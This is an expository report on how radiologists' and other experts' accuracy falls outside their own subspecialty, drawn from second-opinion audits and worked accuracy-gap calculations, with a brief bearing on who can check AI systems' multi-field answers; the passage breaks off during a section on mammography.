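# How expert accuracy changes outside the evaluator's own subspecialty, and what that means for checking AI work

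## What it means to be outside one's field, and how accuracy is measured

Medicine, like most professions, divides into specialties and subspecialties. Some radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, concentrate on the brain and spine, others on the breast, the chest, the abdomen or children. Research science divides in much the same way. However narrow their daily work, a radiologist can still report a brain scan or a chest scan, and a biology professor can review papers from all over biology. Measuring how much accuracy such experts lose outside their own subspecialty requires careful definitions of "outside" and "accurate".

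### How radiology divides

In the United States, doctors training as radiologists complete a preparatory year and then a four-year residency, which is supervised hospital training across the whole specialty. Most then take a fellowship, which is further training in one part of it. *Diagnostic Radiology Fellowship Applicant Selection Criteria* cites a 2009 survey in which 93.4% of residents went on to a fellowship, up from 80.1% ten years earlier. European residencies last from three and a half to six years, according to *Radiology residency across Europe* (Neri, Fanni and Cioni, 2026), and subspecialty training there usually adds another year or two.

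A subspecialist is a professional who has further training in one part of a specialty and does most of their work in it. The standard example is the neuroradiologist, who reads images of the brain, spine, head and neck. A generalist is a qualified professional who works across the whole specialty without concentrating on one part.

These definitions don't fit the workforce neatly, and certificates can't identify every subspecialist. The American Board of Radiology (ABR) certifies neuroradiologists who have completed a one-year fellowship and a further year of practice or training, at least a third of it in neuroradiology, and who pass an examination. But ABR's *Get Certified in Subspecialties* lists no certificate in breast imaging, although breast imagers make up 8.4% of American radiologists, according to *Study Shows More than Half Radiologists are Generalists vs. Subspecialists* from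 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

That count used billing instead, classing radiologists with more than half of their billed work in one subspecialty as subspecialists and everyone else as generalists. It found that 55% of the radiologists who billed Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, between 2012 and 2014 were generalists, although they still spent about a third of their time on a single subspecialty. *Increasing Subspecialization of the National Radiologist Workforce* (Rosenkrantz, Hughes and Duszak, 2020) used the same 50% threshold and found that 37.1% of radiologists were subspecialists in 2012, rising to 44.6% in 2017. For the years both counts cover, the share of subspecialists is 45% in the first and 37% to 39% in the second, so the label seems to depend a good deal on how the work is counted.

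Hospitals can define subspecialists even more loosely. *Do oncologists prefer subspecialty radiology reports?* (Rizzo, Del Grande and colleagues, 2021) describes a Swiss hospital network where a radiologist could join the subspecialist group for cancer imaging after five years' experience in the field and regular attendance at relevant courses. No certificate in cancer imaging existed. The network's generalists divided their work by imaging technique rather than by part of the body.

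Subspecialties are themselves subdivided. At a 2015 meeting of radiological societies, N. Reed Dunnick of the RSNA pointed out that neuroradiology splits into areas such as brain, spine, and head and neck, and that even "general radiologists" now restrict what they read to some extent. According to the *Summary of the proceedings of the International Summit 2015* (2016), much of the meeting was about the "multispecialty" radiologist, who has subspecialty training but practises in several areas.

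In-field and out-of-field describe a pairing of one evaluator with one case. A case is in-field if it falls inside the part of the profession in which the evaluator trained and practises, and out-of-field if it falls outside. Sometimes an evaluator's training and practice differ. For example, a fellowship-trained neuroradiologist in a small hospital may read chest scans every day, and researchers will disagree about whether those scans are out-of-field.

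### Three comparisons that look alike

Suppose somebody claims that radiologists get worse outside their field. Quite different kinds of data could stand behind the claim.

A generalist reading brain scans is not working outside their field, because brain scans are part of a generalist's ordinary work. When a study compares generalists with subspecialists on these scans, the gap between them reflects depth of specialisation. This includes the subspecialists' extra year of training, the many more brain scans they have read, and any other differences, such as the hospitals they work in and the colleagues they can ask.

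The data might instead compare an in-field specialist with an out-of-field specialist, such as a neuroradiologist and a chest radiologist reading the same brain scans. This is closer to the claim, because both doctors have done a fellowship and the chest radiologist is working outside their subspecialty. But the neuroradiologist might simply be better at reading every kind of scan. Recruiting fifty of each averages out chance differences between individuals, but it doesn't help if, for instance, the ablest residents tend to choose neuroradiology.

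The remaining option is to test the same person on cases inside and outside their field. For example, a neuroradiologist reads both brain scans and chest scans, and the researchers compare the two scores. Talent, conscientiousness and years of experience cannot explain the difference, because they are the same for both scores. Only this comparison measures what happens when an evaluator leaves their field, because it changes the field while keeping the evaluator the same.

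Comparing an expert's accuracy inside and outside their field has a weakness, because the cases change too. Researchers who compare two imaging techniques can avoid this problem. As *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* explains, they often have the same radiologists read the same patients, so that only the technique differs. Researchers can't do this when comparing fields, because brain scans and chest scans are different cases. If a neuroradiologist does worse on the chest scans, those scans may have been harder for everyone.

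One reader's scores can't separate the effect of leaving the field from a difference in case difficulty, but adding a reader from the other field makes this possible. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* calls a design "fully crossed" when each reader evaluates every case under each test. Similarly, suppose a neuroradiologist and a chest radiologist both read the same brain scans and the same chest scans. The neuroradiologist gets 93% of the brain scans right and 84% of the chest scans, a fall of 9 points outside the field. The chest radiologist gets 91% of the chest scans and 86% of the brain scans, a fall of 5. Assume that leaving the field lowers each reader's accuracy by the same number of points, *h*, and that chest scans are harder for everybody by *d* points. Then *h* + *d* = 9 and *h* − *d* = 5, so *h* = 7 and *d* = 2. Leaving the field therefore accounts for 7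 points of the neuroradiologist's fall, and the harder scans account for the other 2.

Comparisons between different people are still useful. A hospital deciding whether to send its brain scans to a neuroradiologist wants to know the difference in accuracy between subspecialists and generalists, whatever causes it. But it is a mistake to quote that difference as the accuracy an expert loses by working outside their own field.

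### Measuring accuracy on 100 invented scans

In a hypothetical set of 100 brain scans, 20 show a mass and 80 do not. Researchers know which are which because surgeons later removed tissue or years of follow-up found nothing. This independent evidence, taken as the truth about a case, is called the reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and reserves "gold standard" for an error-free method.

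A generalist reads all 100 scans. A neuroradiologist then reads them without seeing the generalist's reports. Each may answer only "mass" or "no mass".

| | 20 scans with a mass | 80 scans without a mass |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers right | 12 | 69 |
| Only the neuroradiologist right | 5 | 7 |
| Only the generalist right | 2 | 3 |
| Both readers wrong | 1 | 1 |

Sensitivity is the share of true problems that a reader finds. The generalist found 14 of the 20 masses (12 + 2), or 70%, and the neuroradiologist found 17, or 85%. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that a reader correctly calls clear. The generalist correctly cleared 72 of the 80 scans without a mass, or 90%, and the neuroradiologist cleared 76, or 95%. Over all 100 scans, the generalist was right on 86 and the neuroradiologist on 93.

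Measuring accuracy requires both sensitivity and specificity. An anxious reader who reported a mass whenever in doubt might find 19 of the 20 masses but also report one on 30 of the 80 clear scans. That reader's sensitivity would be 95%, better than the neuroradiologist's, but the specificity would be 62.5%. An expert who is unsure in an unfamiliar area could easily start to over-report in this way, and a study that counted only missed problems would then show no loss of accuracy.

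Accuracy figures also depend on more than the reader. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting, how patients present and which tests they have already had. The generalist's 70% applies to these 20 masses. It would probably be higher for larger masses, and might well be lower for the puzzling cases that smaller hospitals refer to large centres.

Hospitals usually have to judge accuracy without knowing the true diagnosis. Surgery or autopsy sometimes proves it, but Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, notes that this is not a common basis for deciding whether a radiologist made an error. The commonly accepted test is whether a report departs substantially from the consensus of the radiologist's peers. Hindsight can also distort this judgment, because people who know how a case turned out tend to believe they would have seen it coming,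 so an abnormality that was easy to miss at the time looks obvious afterwards.

Hospitals do have second opinions, which are fresh interpretations of cases that another professional has already reported. Radiologists also call them secondary interpretations. The discrepancy rate is the share of cases in which the second reader's report differs from the first. In the invented set, the readers differ on 5 + 7 + 2 + 3 = 17 scans, so the rate is 17%.

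This measures disagreement and is not an error rate for any reader. Burti, Zotti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, which draws heavily on human radiology, that calling a report an error requires a reference standard, and that two readers who agree may share the same mistake. The readers in the table share a mistake twice.

The arithmetic shows how far disagreement can stray from the quantity of interest. The discrepancy rate adds together the scans on which one reader alone went wrong, 12 for the generalist and 5 for the neuroradiologist. The gap in accuracy subtracts them: 12 − 5 = 7 points. Had each reader alone gone wrong on 8 scans, the discrepancy rate would have been 16% and the gap zero. With yes-or-no answers the discrepancy rate sets a ceiling on the accuracy gap and says little else about its size. (Real reports run to several paragraphs,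 so two readers can also disagree and both be wrong.)

A common shortcut is to treat the subspecialist's second reading as the truth. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review*, warn that this may inflate the discrepancy rate, since the second reader decides what belongs in the report. In the table, the shortcut gives the generalist 17 errors instead of the true 14, because it includes the 5 scans on which only the neuroradiologist was wrong and leaves out the 2 on which both were wrong.

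Many discrepancies don't matter to anyone, so reports are also compared for major discrepancies, which are differences large enough to matter for the patient's care. Suppose that in 11 of the 17 cases the patient would have had the same follow-up scan whichever report arrived, and that in the other 6 the treatment would have changed. The major discrepancy rate across all the cases is then 6%. This rate depends on someone's judgment of which discrepancies are major, and Geijer and Geijer found that definitions of a clinically important discrepancy varied too widely to combine the published rates meaningfully in one analysis. According to *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, the American College of Radiology's scoring system, RADPEER, does at least record separately whether the first reader should have detected the finding and whether the difference is clinically significant.

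The last measure, the detection rate, is the probability that a reviewer finds a flaw that is present, so it suits the checking of finished work. The generalist's 100 reports can serve as an example of such work. Fourteen are wrong, and the neuroradiologist's own reading contradicts 12 of those, a detection rate of 86%. It also contradicts 5 correct reports, so false alarms need counting too. The same measure applies to a mathematician looking for a gap in a proof or a chemist looking for a bad step in a protocol.

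### What shape the loss could take

Even a proper measurement of the loss in accuracy outside an evaluator's field, made on the same people with a reference standard and a correction for difficulty, leaves open how the loss changes with distance from the evaluator's own practice. Cases can be ordered by that distance. For a neuroradiologist who mostly reads adult brains, the order might be brain, spine, neck, chest, knee. For scientists, distance usually means intellectual distance, or how little an evaluator's own research topics overlap with those of the work under review.

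Accuracy might drop suddenly at the edge of the subspecialty. The neuroradiologist would then score about 93% on each of brain, spine and neck, which all belong to neuroradiology, and about 80% on both chest and knee.

Accuracy might instead decline gradually with distance, from 93% on the brain through 90%, 87% and 83% to 79% on the knee. It would then already be falling within the subspecialty, with no particular change at the official boundary.

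A study that compares only in-field and out-of-field cases cannot show whether accuracy drops abruptly at the field's boundary or declines gradually with distance from the evaluator's expertise, because either pattern would fit two data points. Distinguishing them requires cases at several distances, preferably at least two on each side of the boundary.

There might also be no measurable loss at any distance from the reader's field. This is the easiest result to get by accident. Suppose a reader gets 93 of 100 in-field scans right and 90 of 100 out-of-field scans. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 5 percentage points to a loss of about 11. To support a claim of no loss, a study needs enough cases to rule out any loss that would matter, and the cases must be hard enough that a weaker reader could get them wrong.

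How much accuracy falls outside an expert's field is separate from how suddenly it falls. Accuracy can drop suddenly by only 2 points, which few patients would ever notice, or decline gradually to a very poor level. People sometimes call the change a "collapse", a word that implies the fall is both sudden and large.

How accuracy changes outside a checker's subspecialty affects who is needed to check an AI system's work. One answer may combine statistics, immunology and chemistry, so almost any single checker will be outside their field for part of it. If error detection rates drop as soon as checkers leave their subspecialty, each part needs its own subspecialist. If the rates decline gradually with distance, a checker from a neighbouring subfield may be good enough for much of the work, provided somebody knows which subfields are close. If there is no measurable loss, one competent person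 could check the whole answer.

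## Second-opinion audits of referred radiology patients

A second-opinion audit compares two radiologists' reports on the same scans. Patients referred from a local hospital to a specialist centre usually bring their scans and the local radiologist's report. Before treatment starts, one of the centre's subspecialists often reads the scans and writes a second report. Some centres require this for every outside scan, while at others the treating doctor has to ask for it. Both reports stay on file, so researchers can later collect a few hundred pairs, mark those that differ, and check surgical or follow-up records to see which reader was right.

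Audits of second opinions have many cases to draw on. Torok, Lee and colleagues, in *Neuroradiology second opinion consultation service*, counted 11,753 second-opinion reports from Johns Hopkins University's neuroradiologists in 2010 alone. *The rise of secondary imaging interpretations* (Medical Xpress, 2018) describes an analysis of Medicare claims in which second readings of seven types of scan grew by more than 20% a year between 2003 and 2016, at least a tenfold rise overall.

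### The pooled figures

In 2018 Andrew Rosenkrantz and colleagues published a meta-analysis of these audits, which pooled the results of 29 studies with 12,676 rereads. According to Yee's *Second image interpretations change patient management* (2018), the second report differed from the first in 32.2% of cases, and the reread changed the patient's management in 18.6%. Where the two reports differed, the second was right 90.5% of the time.

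| Type of examination | Discrepancy rate |
|---|---|
| Body (mainly chest, abdomen and pelvis) | 43.8% |
| Breast | 39.9% |
| Paediatric | 35.5% |
| Musculoskeletal | 34.0% |
| Cancer | 32.7% |
| Neuroradiology | 23.8% |
| Trauma | 19.7% |

(These groups can overlap. A scan of a child's brain tumour could belong to three of them.)

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies in the same year but described discrepancy rates as "rather low", from 0.4% to 22%. The two reviews conflict less than they appear to, because Geijer and Geijer included many studies in which the second reader was a peer, no more specialised than the first, and their range covers only significant discrepancies. The 0.4% comes from emergency head scans, and the 22% seems to come from an audit of children referred to a specialist hospital. Geijer and Geijer also looked separately at rereads by subspecialists and were surprised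 by how often the original report changed. In abdominal imaging, mostly for suspected cancer, the rates ranged from about 12% to 50%.

### From disagreement to a gap in accuracy

An audit that also checks which reader was right comes close to measuring the gap in accuracy between them. Call the discrepancy rate *d*. Among the discrepant cases, let *q* be the share in which the second reader was right and *p* the share in which the first reader was right. When the readers agree, they are right together or wrong together, and neither gains on the other. The whole difference in accuracy therefore comes from the disputed cases:

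accuracy gap = *d*(*q* − *p*)

For the invented set of 100 brain scans, this gives 17% × (12/17 − 5/17), the same 7 points as the direct count.

Most audits publish *q* but not *p*. *p* is at most 1 − *q*, and it is smaller if both readers are sometimes wrong in different ways. The gap is therefore at least *d*(2*q* − 1) and at most *dq*. For the meta-analysis, the lower limit is 0.322 × (2 × 0.905 − 1), or about 26 percentage points, and the upper limit is about 29.

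This calculation assumes that the disputes settled by surgery or follow-up are typical of all disputes. It also counts every discrepancy. If we count only the 18.6% of rereads that changed management, and assume the second reader was right just as often in those, the lower limit falls to 15 points. The formula also doesn't give either reader's actual accuracy, because audits rarely check the cases on which both readers agreed. A gap of 26 points could mean 95% against 69%, or 70% against 44%.

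One audit checked both readers on the same patients, including cases where they agreed. In *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management*, Lysack, Hoy and colleagues (2013) studied 94 patients with known or suspected head and neck cancer who came to a Calgary hospital with outside scans. A neuroradiologist had written a second report on each patient. Three reviewers read the 188 reports in random order and worked out from each one the cancer's stage, meaning how far it had spread. Thirty of the patients had surgery, which provided a reference standard. The original reports had the stage right in 12 of the 30 and the second reports in 28, a gap of 53 points. The stage changed in 17 cases, and the second reader was right in 16 of those and the first in none, so the formula gives the same gap (17/30 × 16/17 = 53%). If we had known only *q*, the share of changed cases in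 which the second reader was right, the lower limit for the gap would have been 50 points.

Some of the 53-point difference comes from how the first radiologists wrote their reports. Staging requires a category for the size and extent of the main tumour. In 14 of the 30 surgical cases, the reviewers could not assign one from the original report, compared with 3 for the second reports. A report that lacks the details needed for staging is incomplete, which is a different mistake from being false. The two sets of reports were much closer on spread to the lymph nodes, at 57% and 70% correct. But some original reports did miss the disease itself. One report on an 81-year-old man noted an enlarged lymph node but left out a 2.5 cm tumour behind his back teeth.

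### Audits of bones, brains, children and breasts

*Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (2016) is among the largest audits. It covered 3,165 outside CT and MRI scans of bones, joints and muscles that one academic hospital received for a second opinion over two years. Of these, 2,326 came with an outside report. Two radiologists in fellowship training compared the outside and second-opinion reports on a five-point scale, and counted a difference as clinically important if it was likely to change the patient's management. They found such a difference in 610 scans (26.2%). The rate was 36.3% among tumour cases and just under 20% among the rest. Pathology reports later settled 407 of the disagreements, and the second reader was right in 334 of them (82%).

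Chalian, Del Grande and colleagues (2013) reported a lower count from the same audit in an earlier conference presentation, *Second-opinion Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology*. They found 472 important differences in the same 2,326 scans, or 20.3%, which narrows the gap from 17 points to 13. Both versions report very good agreement on the scoring (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), so the rate can evidently differ even when scorers agree closely.

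The usual reference for neuroradiology is a 2010 audit by Zan, Yousem and colleagues, but secondary accounts differ on its size. Geijer and Geijer list 4,534 cases, while *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* gives 7,465. radRounds, a networking site for radiologists, reports both numbers, as 4,534 out of 7,465 cases, with 347 discrepancies. The smaller number must be the denominator, because all these accounts quote a discrepancy rate of 7.7%, and 347 is 7.7% of 4,534 but 4.6% of 7,465. The other 2,931 scans apparently had no outside report to compare, as was true of a quarter of the musculoskeletal scans. Where a definite diagnosis was available, the second reader was right in 84% of the disagreements, so the gap in accuracy between the two readers is at least 5 percentage points.

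A smaller British audit found more disagreement. In *The role of specialist neuroradiology second opinion reporting*, by Briggs and colleagues, neuroradiologists gave second opinions on 506 scans that general radiologists had already reported. They recorded major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21%. The audit had no reference standard, so the 13% is only an upper limit on the gap between the two groups' rates of clinically serious errors.

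*Second Opinion Interpretations by Specialty Radiologists at a Pediatric Hospital* (Eakins, Ellis and colleagues, 2012) compared 773 pairs of reports on children and found major disagreements in 168 (21.7%). The researchers randomly selected 50 major disagreements from the neuroradiology scans and 50 from the body scans, and traced the final diagnosis in 96 of these cases. The second reader was right in 83, the first reader in 9, and neither in 4. The published accuracy of 90.2% for the second reader excludes the 4 cases where neither was right. Because the researchers counted both readers' successes, the formula gives a single figure for the gap in each group, which is 29 points on body scans and 8 on neuroradiology scans.

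| Audit | Discrepant (*d*) | Second reader right (*q*) | First reader right (*p*) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 32.2% | 90.5% | not given | 26 to 29 |
| Musculoskeletal | 26.2% | 82.1% | not given | 17 to 22 |
| Neuroradiology, Zan and colleagues | 7.7% | 84% | not given | 5 to 6 |
| Children, body scans | 32.5% | 93.8% | 4.2% | 29 |
| Children, neuroradiology | 12.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 8 |
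| Head and neck cancer stage, surgical cases | 56.7% | 94.1% | 0% | 53 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the meta-analysis row covers all discrepancies, the next four only important ones, and the last any change of stage. Still, first readers disagreed with the subspecialist less often in the two general neuroradiology rows. Among the children, disputes over these scans were also settled in the first reader's favor more often, in 7 of 48 cases against 2 of 48 for body scans.

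A second reading of breast images can find more cancers but also lead to more biopsies. Radiology Business' *51% of patients seeking second-opinion review from breast imaging specialists* describes 147 patients who had sought a second opinion themselves. The specialists disagreed with the original interpretation 47% of the time. They recommended 28 biopsies, of which 20 found no cancer and 8 found cancers that would otherwise have been missed, out of 23 eventually diagnosed. The specialists also downgraded 24 of the 96 lesions that the first readers had called suspicious.

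The highest discrepancy rate comes from body MRI. Kostrubiak and colleagues found discrepancies in 246 of 357 rereads (68.9%), according to Health Imaging's *Medical center urges others to utilize secondary imaging reads*. They counted a discrepancy whenever the answer to the referring doctor's question differed between the two reports. AuntMinnie reports that most of these errors lay in interpreting an abnormality rather than failing to see it. Most errors in the musculoskeletal audit were also in interpretation, but about two-thirds of the important discrepancies in Zan's neuroradiology audit concerned detection.

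### Which patients get a second opinion

Doctors refer patients to specialist centres because their cases are complicated, and any two readers have more to disagree about in a complicated scan. Lysack and colleagues cite a discrepancy rate of about 3% for general practice, where many scans are normal, and note that the rate can be ten times higher among patients who all have disease.

Discrepancy rates can vary with the type of injury, even within a single hospital. In *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams*, Crone, VanZant and colleagues (2025) compared the original reports on 301 scans of injured patients transferred to an Indiana trauma centre during 2023 with rereads by the centre's emergency radiologists. They found a major discrepancy in 26 scans (8.6%) and a minor one in another 49. The major rate was 15 in 103 after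 motor vehicle collisions and 5 in 128 after falls. The same group of rereaders therefore found major discrepancies almost four times as often after collisions, perhaps because people in collisions tend to have several injuries at once, some of them subtle. Local hospitals would appear far more accurate at a centre that received mostly fall patients, simply because of the mix of injuries.

Selection bias is worse when someone decides scan by scan whether to request a second report. Applied Radiology's *Second opinion readings on outside studies* describes a trauma service where radiologists usually wrote a formal second report only if they had a major disagreement with the first, so an audit of those reports would have found discrepancies in nearly all of them. AuntMinnieEurope's *Second-opinion gynecologic MRIs may prevent surgery* reports a milder version of this problem. Its researchers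 accepted that their rate might have been different if they had reread every outside scan. In breast imaging, *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* summarises a cancer centre audit by Whorms and colleagues that found 16%, compared with the 47% among patients who sought their own second opinion.

Some audits largely avoid this second layer of selection. The musculoskeletal audit took place under a policy that required all outside imaging to be reread, so the selection of scans did not depend on anyone doubting a particular report. Its patients had still been referred, and two-fifths of the scans were tumour cases.

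The figures are still valid for the centre itself, because the audits measure quite directly how often referred patients' outside reports will mislead it. But it is a mistake to apply a 26-point gap to the ordinary work of a general radiologist.

### What the second reader already knows

The second reader usually has the first report and often has more clinical information. The patient may have had a biopsy or another scan in the meantime, and a surgeon in the same hospital can explain what the report needs to answer. Lysack and colleagues found that second reports routinely discussed the first report's findings and also drew on clinical information that may not have existed when the first radiologist wrote.

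The second reader's extra information alone can produce a gap. Suppose a second generalist, exactly as skilled as the first, rereads 100 scans with the original reports and some new biopsy results, and corrects only the 10 reports that the biopsies contradict. An audit would find a discrepancy rate of 10%, with the second reader right in every disagreement. The formula would give a gap of 10 points, all of it due to the biopsies. To separate this advantage from a subspecialist's skill, an audit would need a generalist to reread the same scans with the same information as the subspecialist.

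Seeing the first report also affects how often the second reader disagrees. Crone and colleagues quote pooled rates of major discrepancy of 2.0% when the second reader could see the original report and 12.1% when they could not. They credit these figures to Geijer and Geijer, but the figures seem to come from a 2014 review of CT by Wu and colleagues, which Geijer and Geijer cite for the same pattern. Readers who start from someone else's conclusion probably drift towards it, and are then likely to raise only the disagreements they feel surest about. That would lower *d* and raise *q*, so the gap could grow or shrink. Second readers may also hold back for social reasons. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* describes interviews in which Dutch cancer specialists giving second opinions said they avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relationships with the referring doctors.

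Researchers can blind the second reader to the original report. For *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, a medical student removed the original report and all its information before two musculoskeletal radiologists read each scan. Audits of routine hospital work can't do this because the second reports already exist.

### Which disputes anyone settles

In the musculoskeletal audit, pathology settled 407 of the 610 disputes. Surgeons and radiologists take tissue mostly from suspected tumours, so the 82% figure probably describes tumour disputes better than those about torn ligaments or fractures. Even on the deliberately harsh assumption that the second reader did no better than the first on the other 203 disputes, the lower limit for the gap would still be a sizeable 11 points, down from 17.

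Whether a biopsy is done can also depend on what the second reader concluded. If they call a lump suspicious, a biopsy follows and shows whether they were right, but if they call it harmless, the patient may go home and a mistake could stay hidden for years. Follow-up scans can reveal such mistakes. In the study of self-referred breast patients, 21 people avoided a biopsy because the specialists had downgraded their lesions, and all were still free of disease on later imaging. But scans can only reveal mistakes in patients who come back, and according to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers began with 245 patients and excluded cases without follow-up, among others, to reach their 147.

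Eakins and colleagues handle this best in their paediatric audit, because they drew their disputes at random and then settled 96 out of 100. Their gaps of 8 and 29 points therefore depend much less on the assumption that settled cases are typical. The remaining doubt is that the final diagnosis sometimes came from clinical follow-up by doctors who presumably had the second report.

The people who judge disagreements also often work at the second reader's hospital. Hatzoglou, Omuro and colleagues reviewed outside and second reports on about 300 scans at a New York cancer centre and passed the discrepant pairs to specialists in brain cancer (*Second-opinion interpretations of neuroimaging studies by oncologic neuroradiologists can help reduce errors*). Health Imaging covered the study under the headline *Oncologic neurorads giving second-opinion reads hit 100 percent correct rate*. No group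 of second readers in the table above was right every time when checked against surgery, pathology or follow-up. Lysack and colleagues admit that their reviewers could tell which reports were second opinions and may have trusted them more. Money might matter as well, since rereading is often unpaid, and both the Rosenkrantz meta-analysis and the paediatric audit end by recommending that policymakers or insurers take its value into account.

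### Who wrote the first report

Most of these audits compare the referring hospital's reports with the receiving hospital's, rather than generalists with subspecialists. Briggs and colleagues do specify that general radiologists wrote the original reports. Eakins and colleagues call their first readers "generalist community radiologists", but their methods include no check of those radiologists' training.

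*Discrepancies between primary and secondary interpretations of pediatric nuclear medicine imaging examinations* (Hoeksema, Hayatghaibi and colleagues, 2025) examined 358 rereads at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. The scans show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. The researchers judged that 60 of the rereads (17%) had changed the report in a way likely to affect care, then searched online for the first readers of those 60 scans. Of the 50 whose subspecialty they give, 28 (56%) were subspecialised in nuclear medicine and 11 in paediatric radiology, while only 6 were general radiologists.

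This doesn't show that nuclear medicine subspecialists make more errors than generalists, because Hoeksema and colleagues didn't look up who had read the 298 unchanged scans. If subspecialists read 80% of those, for example, their reports would have been changed less often than average. The audit also had no reference standard, so some of the changes may have been for the worse. Reviewers also disagreed about which changes were meaningful. A radiologist in fellowship training first marked 80 reports as meaningfully changed, and two experienced colleagues both agreed with 36 of those judgments and both disagreed with 21.

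Some disagreement would remain even if every first reader were a subspecialist in the right field. Geijer and Geijer list one study in which neuroradiologists reread 1,000 of their own department's cases and had clinically significant disagreements in only 2%, compared with the 7.7% that Zan and colleagues found for outside reports. This suggests that most of the 7.7% isn't ordinary variation between readers. But colleagues in one department learn each other's habits, so the 2% may understate that variation. *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* compared pairs of readings at an academic neuroradiology practice, with neither reader seeing the other's report. The readings matched in just 75.6% of cases, although most of the differences would not have affected the patient's care. Geijer and Geijer also found three studies of trauma scans in which radiologists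 of equal standing disagreed on roughly a quarter to a third of cases. In one of those studies, the disagreements changed care for only 2.3% of patients.

All nine Cincinnati rereaders were paediatric radiologists who worked in the nuclear medicine section about one day a week or more, but only two had completed a fellowship in nuclear radiology. When one of the other seven changed a report by a nuclear medicine subspecialist, the rereader had more paediatric training but less formal training in nuclear medicine than the first reader.

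## Radiology studies of routine work, matched readers and known outcomes

Referral audits start from difficult patients, and their second readers usually know more than the first readers did. Rereading a hospital's own routine scans avoids most of the first problem, because nobody chose the patients for being complicated. Some studies also reduce the second problem by checking both readers' findings against what later happened to the patients. Others compare the same group of radiologists inside and outside their fellowship areas.

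### Emergency head CT

General radiologists often report the head CT scans that emergency departments order. Geijer and Geijer list two American studies by Jordan and colleagues in which neuroradiologists reread such reports. In the 2006 study, the neuroradiologists found clinically significant errors in 4 of 1,081 scans (0.4%) and insignificant errors in another 10. In the 2012 study, which covered only strokes without bleeding, they found significant discrepancies in 0.7% of 560 scans, or about 4. Jordan and colleagues concluded in both studies that having neuroradiologists reread these scans was inefficient.

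In *Interpretation of head CT scans in the emergency department* (2007), staff neuroradiologists reread all 3,886 consecutive scans from one year. They disagreed with 2.8% of the reports by general staff radiologists and 2.6% of those by first-year fellows. Only 10 of the disagreements were major misses, which might have delayed treatment. Follow-up supported the neuroradiologist in 3 of those 10 and the first reader in 4, so the formula for the accuracy gap, *d*(*q* − *p*), gives a result slightly below zero. Seven settled cases are far too few to show that the first readers were better, but they give no sign of a large advantage for neuroradiologists.

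The error rate can be low across all scans but higher among those with urgent findings. Suppose that 100 of the 1,081 scans in the 2006 study showed something urgent. The four misses would then be 4% of the urgent findings, about ten times the published rate. Four misses are also so few that the true rate across all scans could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.9%. These studies rule out a large loss of accuracy across emergency head CT as a whole, but not a moderate loss on specific findings such as subtle bleeds.

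### How often specialists disagree with each other

Part of any discrepancy rate is ordinary disagreement between equally accurate readers. Two readers who each err on 1% of scans, usually different ones, will disagree on about 2%. If a reader who errs on 3% replaces one of them, the disagreement rises to about 4%.

This suggests a way to estimate the accuracy gap from disagreement alone. Let *s* be the specialists' error rate and *g* the generalists', and assume that readers make their errors independently. With yes-or-no answers, two specialists disagree on 2*s*(1 − *s*) of scans, and a specialist and a generalist disagree on *g* + *s* − 2*gs*. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

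excess disagreement = (*g* − *s*)(1 − 2*s*)

When errors are rare, the second bracket is close to 1, so the excess over the specialists' baseline roughly equals the gap in accuracy.

Babiarz and Yousem (2012), in *Quality Control in Neuroradiology*, found that neuroradiologists had clinically significant disagreements with colleagues in their own department on 2.0% of 1,000 scans. Subtracting this baseline from Zan and colleagues' 7.7% for outside reports leaves 5.7 points, which fits the gap of 5 to 6 points from Zan's settled disputes.

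The same subtraction doesn't work for emergency head CT, because taking 2.0% from 0.4% would make the general radiologists more accurate than the neuroradiologists. This is probably because the patients differ. Babiarz and Yousem drew their scans from patients who had since had a follow-up scan, many of whom presumably had a known disease, and 12 of their 20 significant discrepancies were on MRI. The baseline also changes with the examination and the method. Geijer and Geijer list a Canadian study of 503 CT scans of the blood vessels in the head and neck, all first reported by a neuroradiologist. Two other neuroradiologists, who could not see those reports, found significant discrepancies in 20 of the scans (4%). *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, the blinded test at an academic practice, found that pairs of neuroradiologists contradicted each other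 on 15.1% of 119 scans.

A fair baseline therefore needs reports by both groups on similar patients, reread in the same way. Physician's Weekly describes a 2021 study that comes close to this. Neuroradiologists reviewed MRI scans of people with confirmed or suspected multiple sclerosis at a meeting of the specialists treating them. General radiologists had written 71% of the original reports and neuroradiologists the other 29%. They amended 42% of the reports, and general radiologists had written 77% of the amended ones. Physician's Weekly gives an amendment rate of 46% for general radiologists, and its figures imply about 33% for neuroradiologists, a difference of only about 13 points. An audit of the general radiologists' reports alone would have found the 46% rate but had nothing to compare it with.

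*An Evaluation of a Neuroinflammatory Imaging Meeting in MS Care* (2026) found that general radiologists at a Belfast clinic had written 98 of the 139 reports that specialists changed, or 70.5%. As with the Cincinnati rereads, this figure means little without knowing what share of all the reports general radiologists wrote. If they wrote 71%, as in the 2021 study, the specialists changed general radiologists' reports no more often than neuroradiologists' reports.

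### Mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays

In 2002, Edward Sickles and colleagues compared how breast imaging specialists and general radiologists in an academic practice read screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms. Biopsies confirm the cancers that radiologists find on these X-rays. The specialists' cancer detection rate was 76% higher, according to Radiology Business' *Studies Support Error Theory*, and about 77% higher for early cancers. AuntMinnie's *Breast imagers have the edge but general rads hold their own* reports that the specialists also recalled a smaller share of women for further tests, so they didn't find more cancers simply by flagging more scans.

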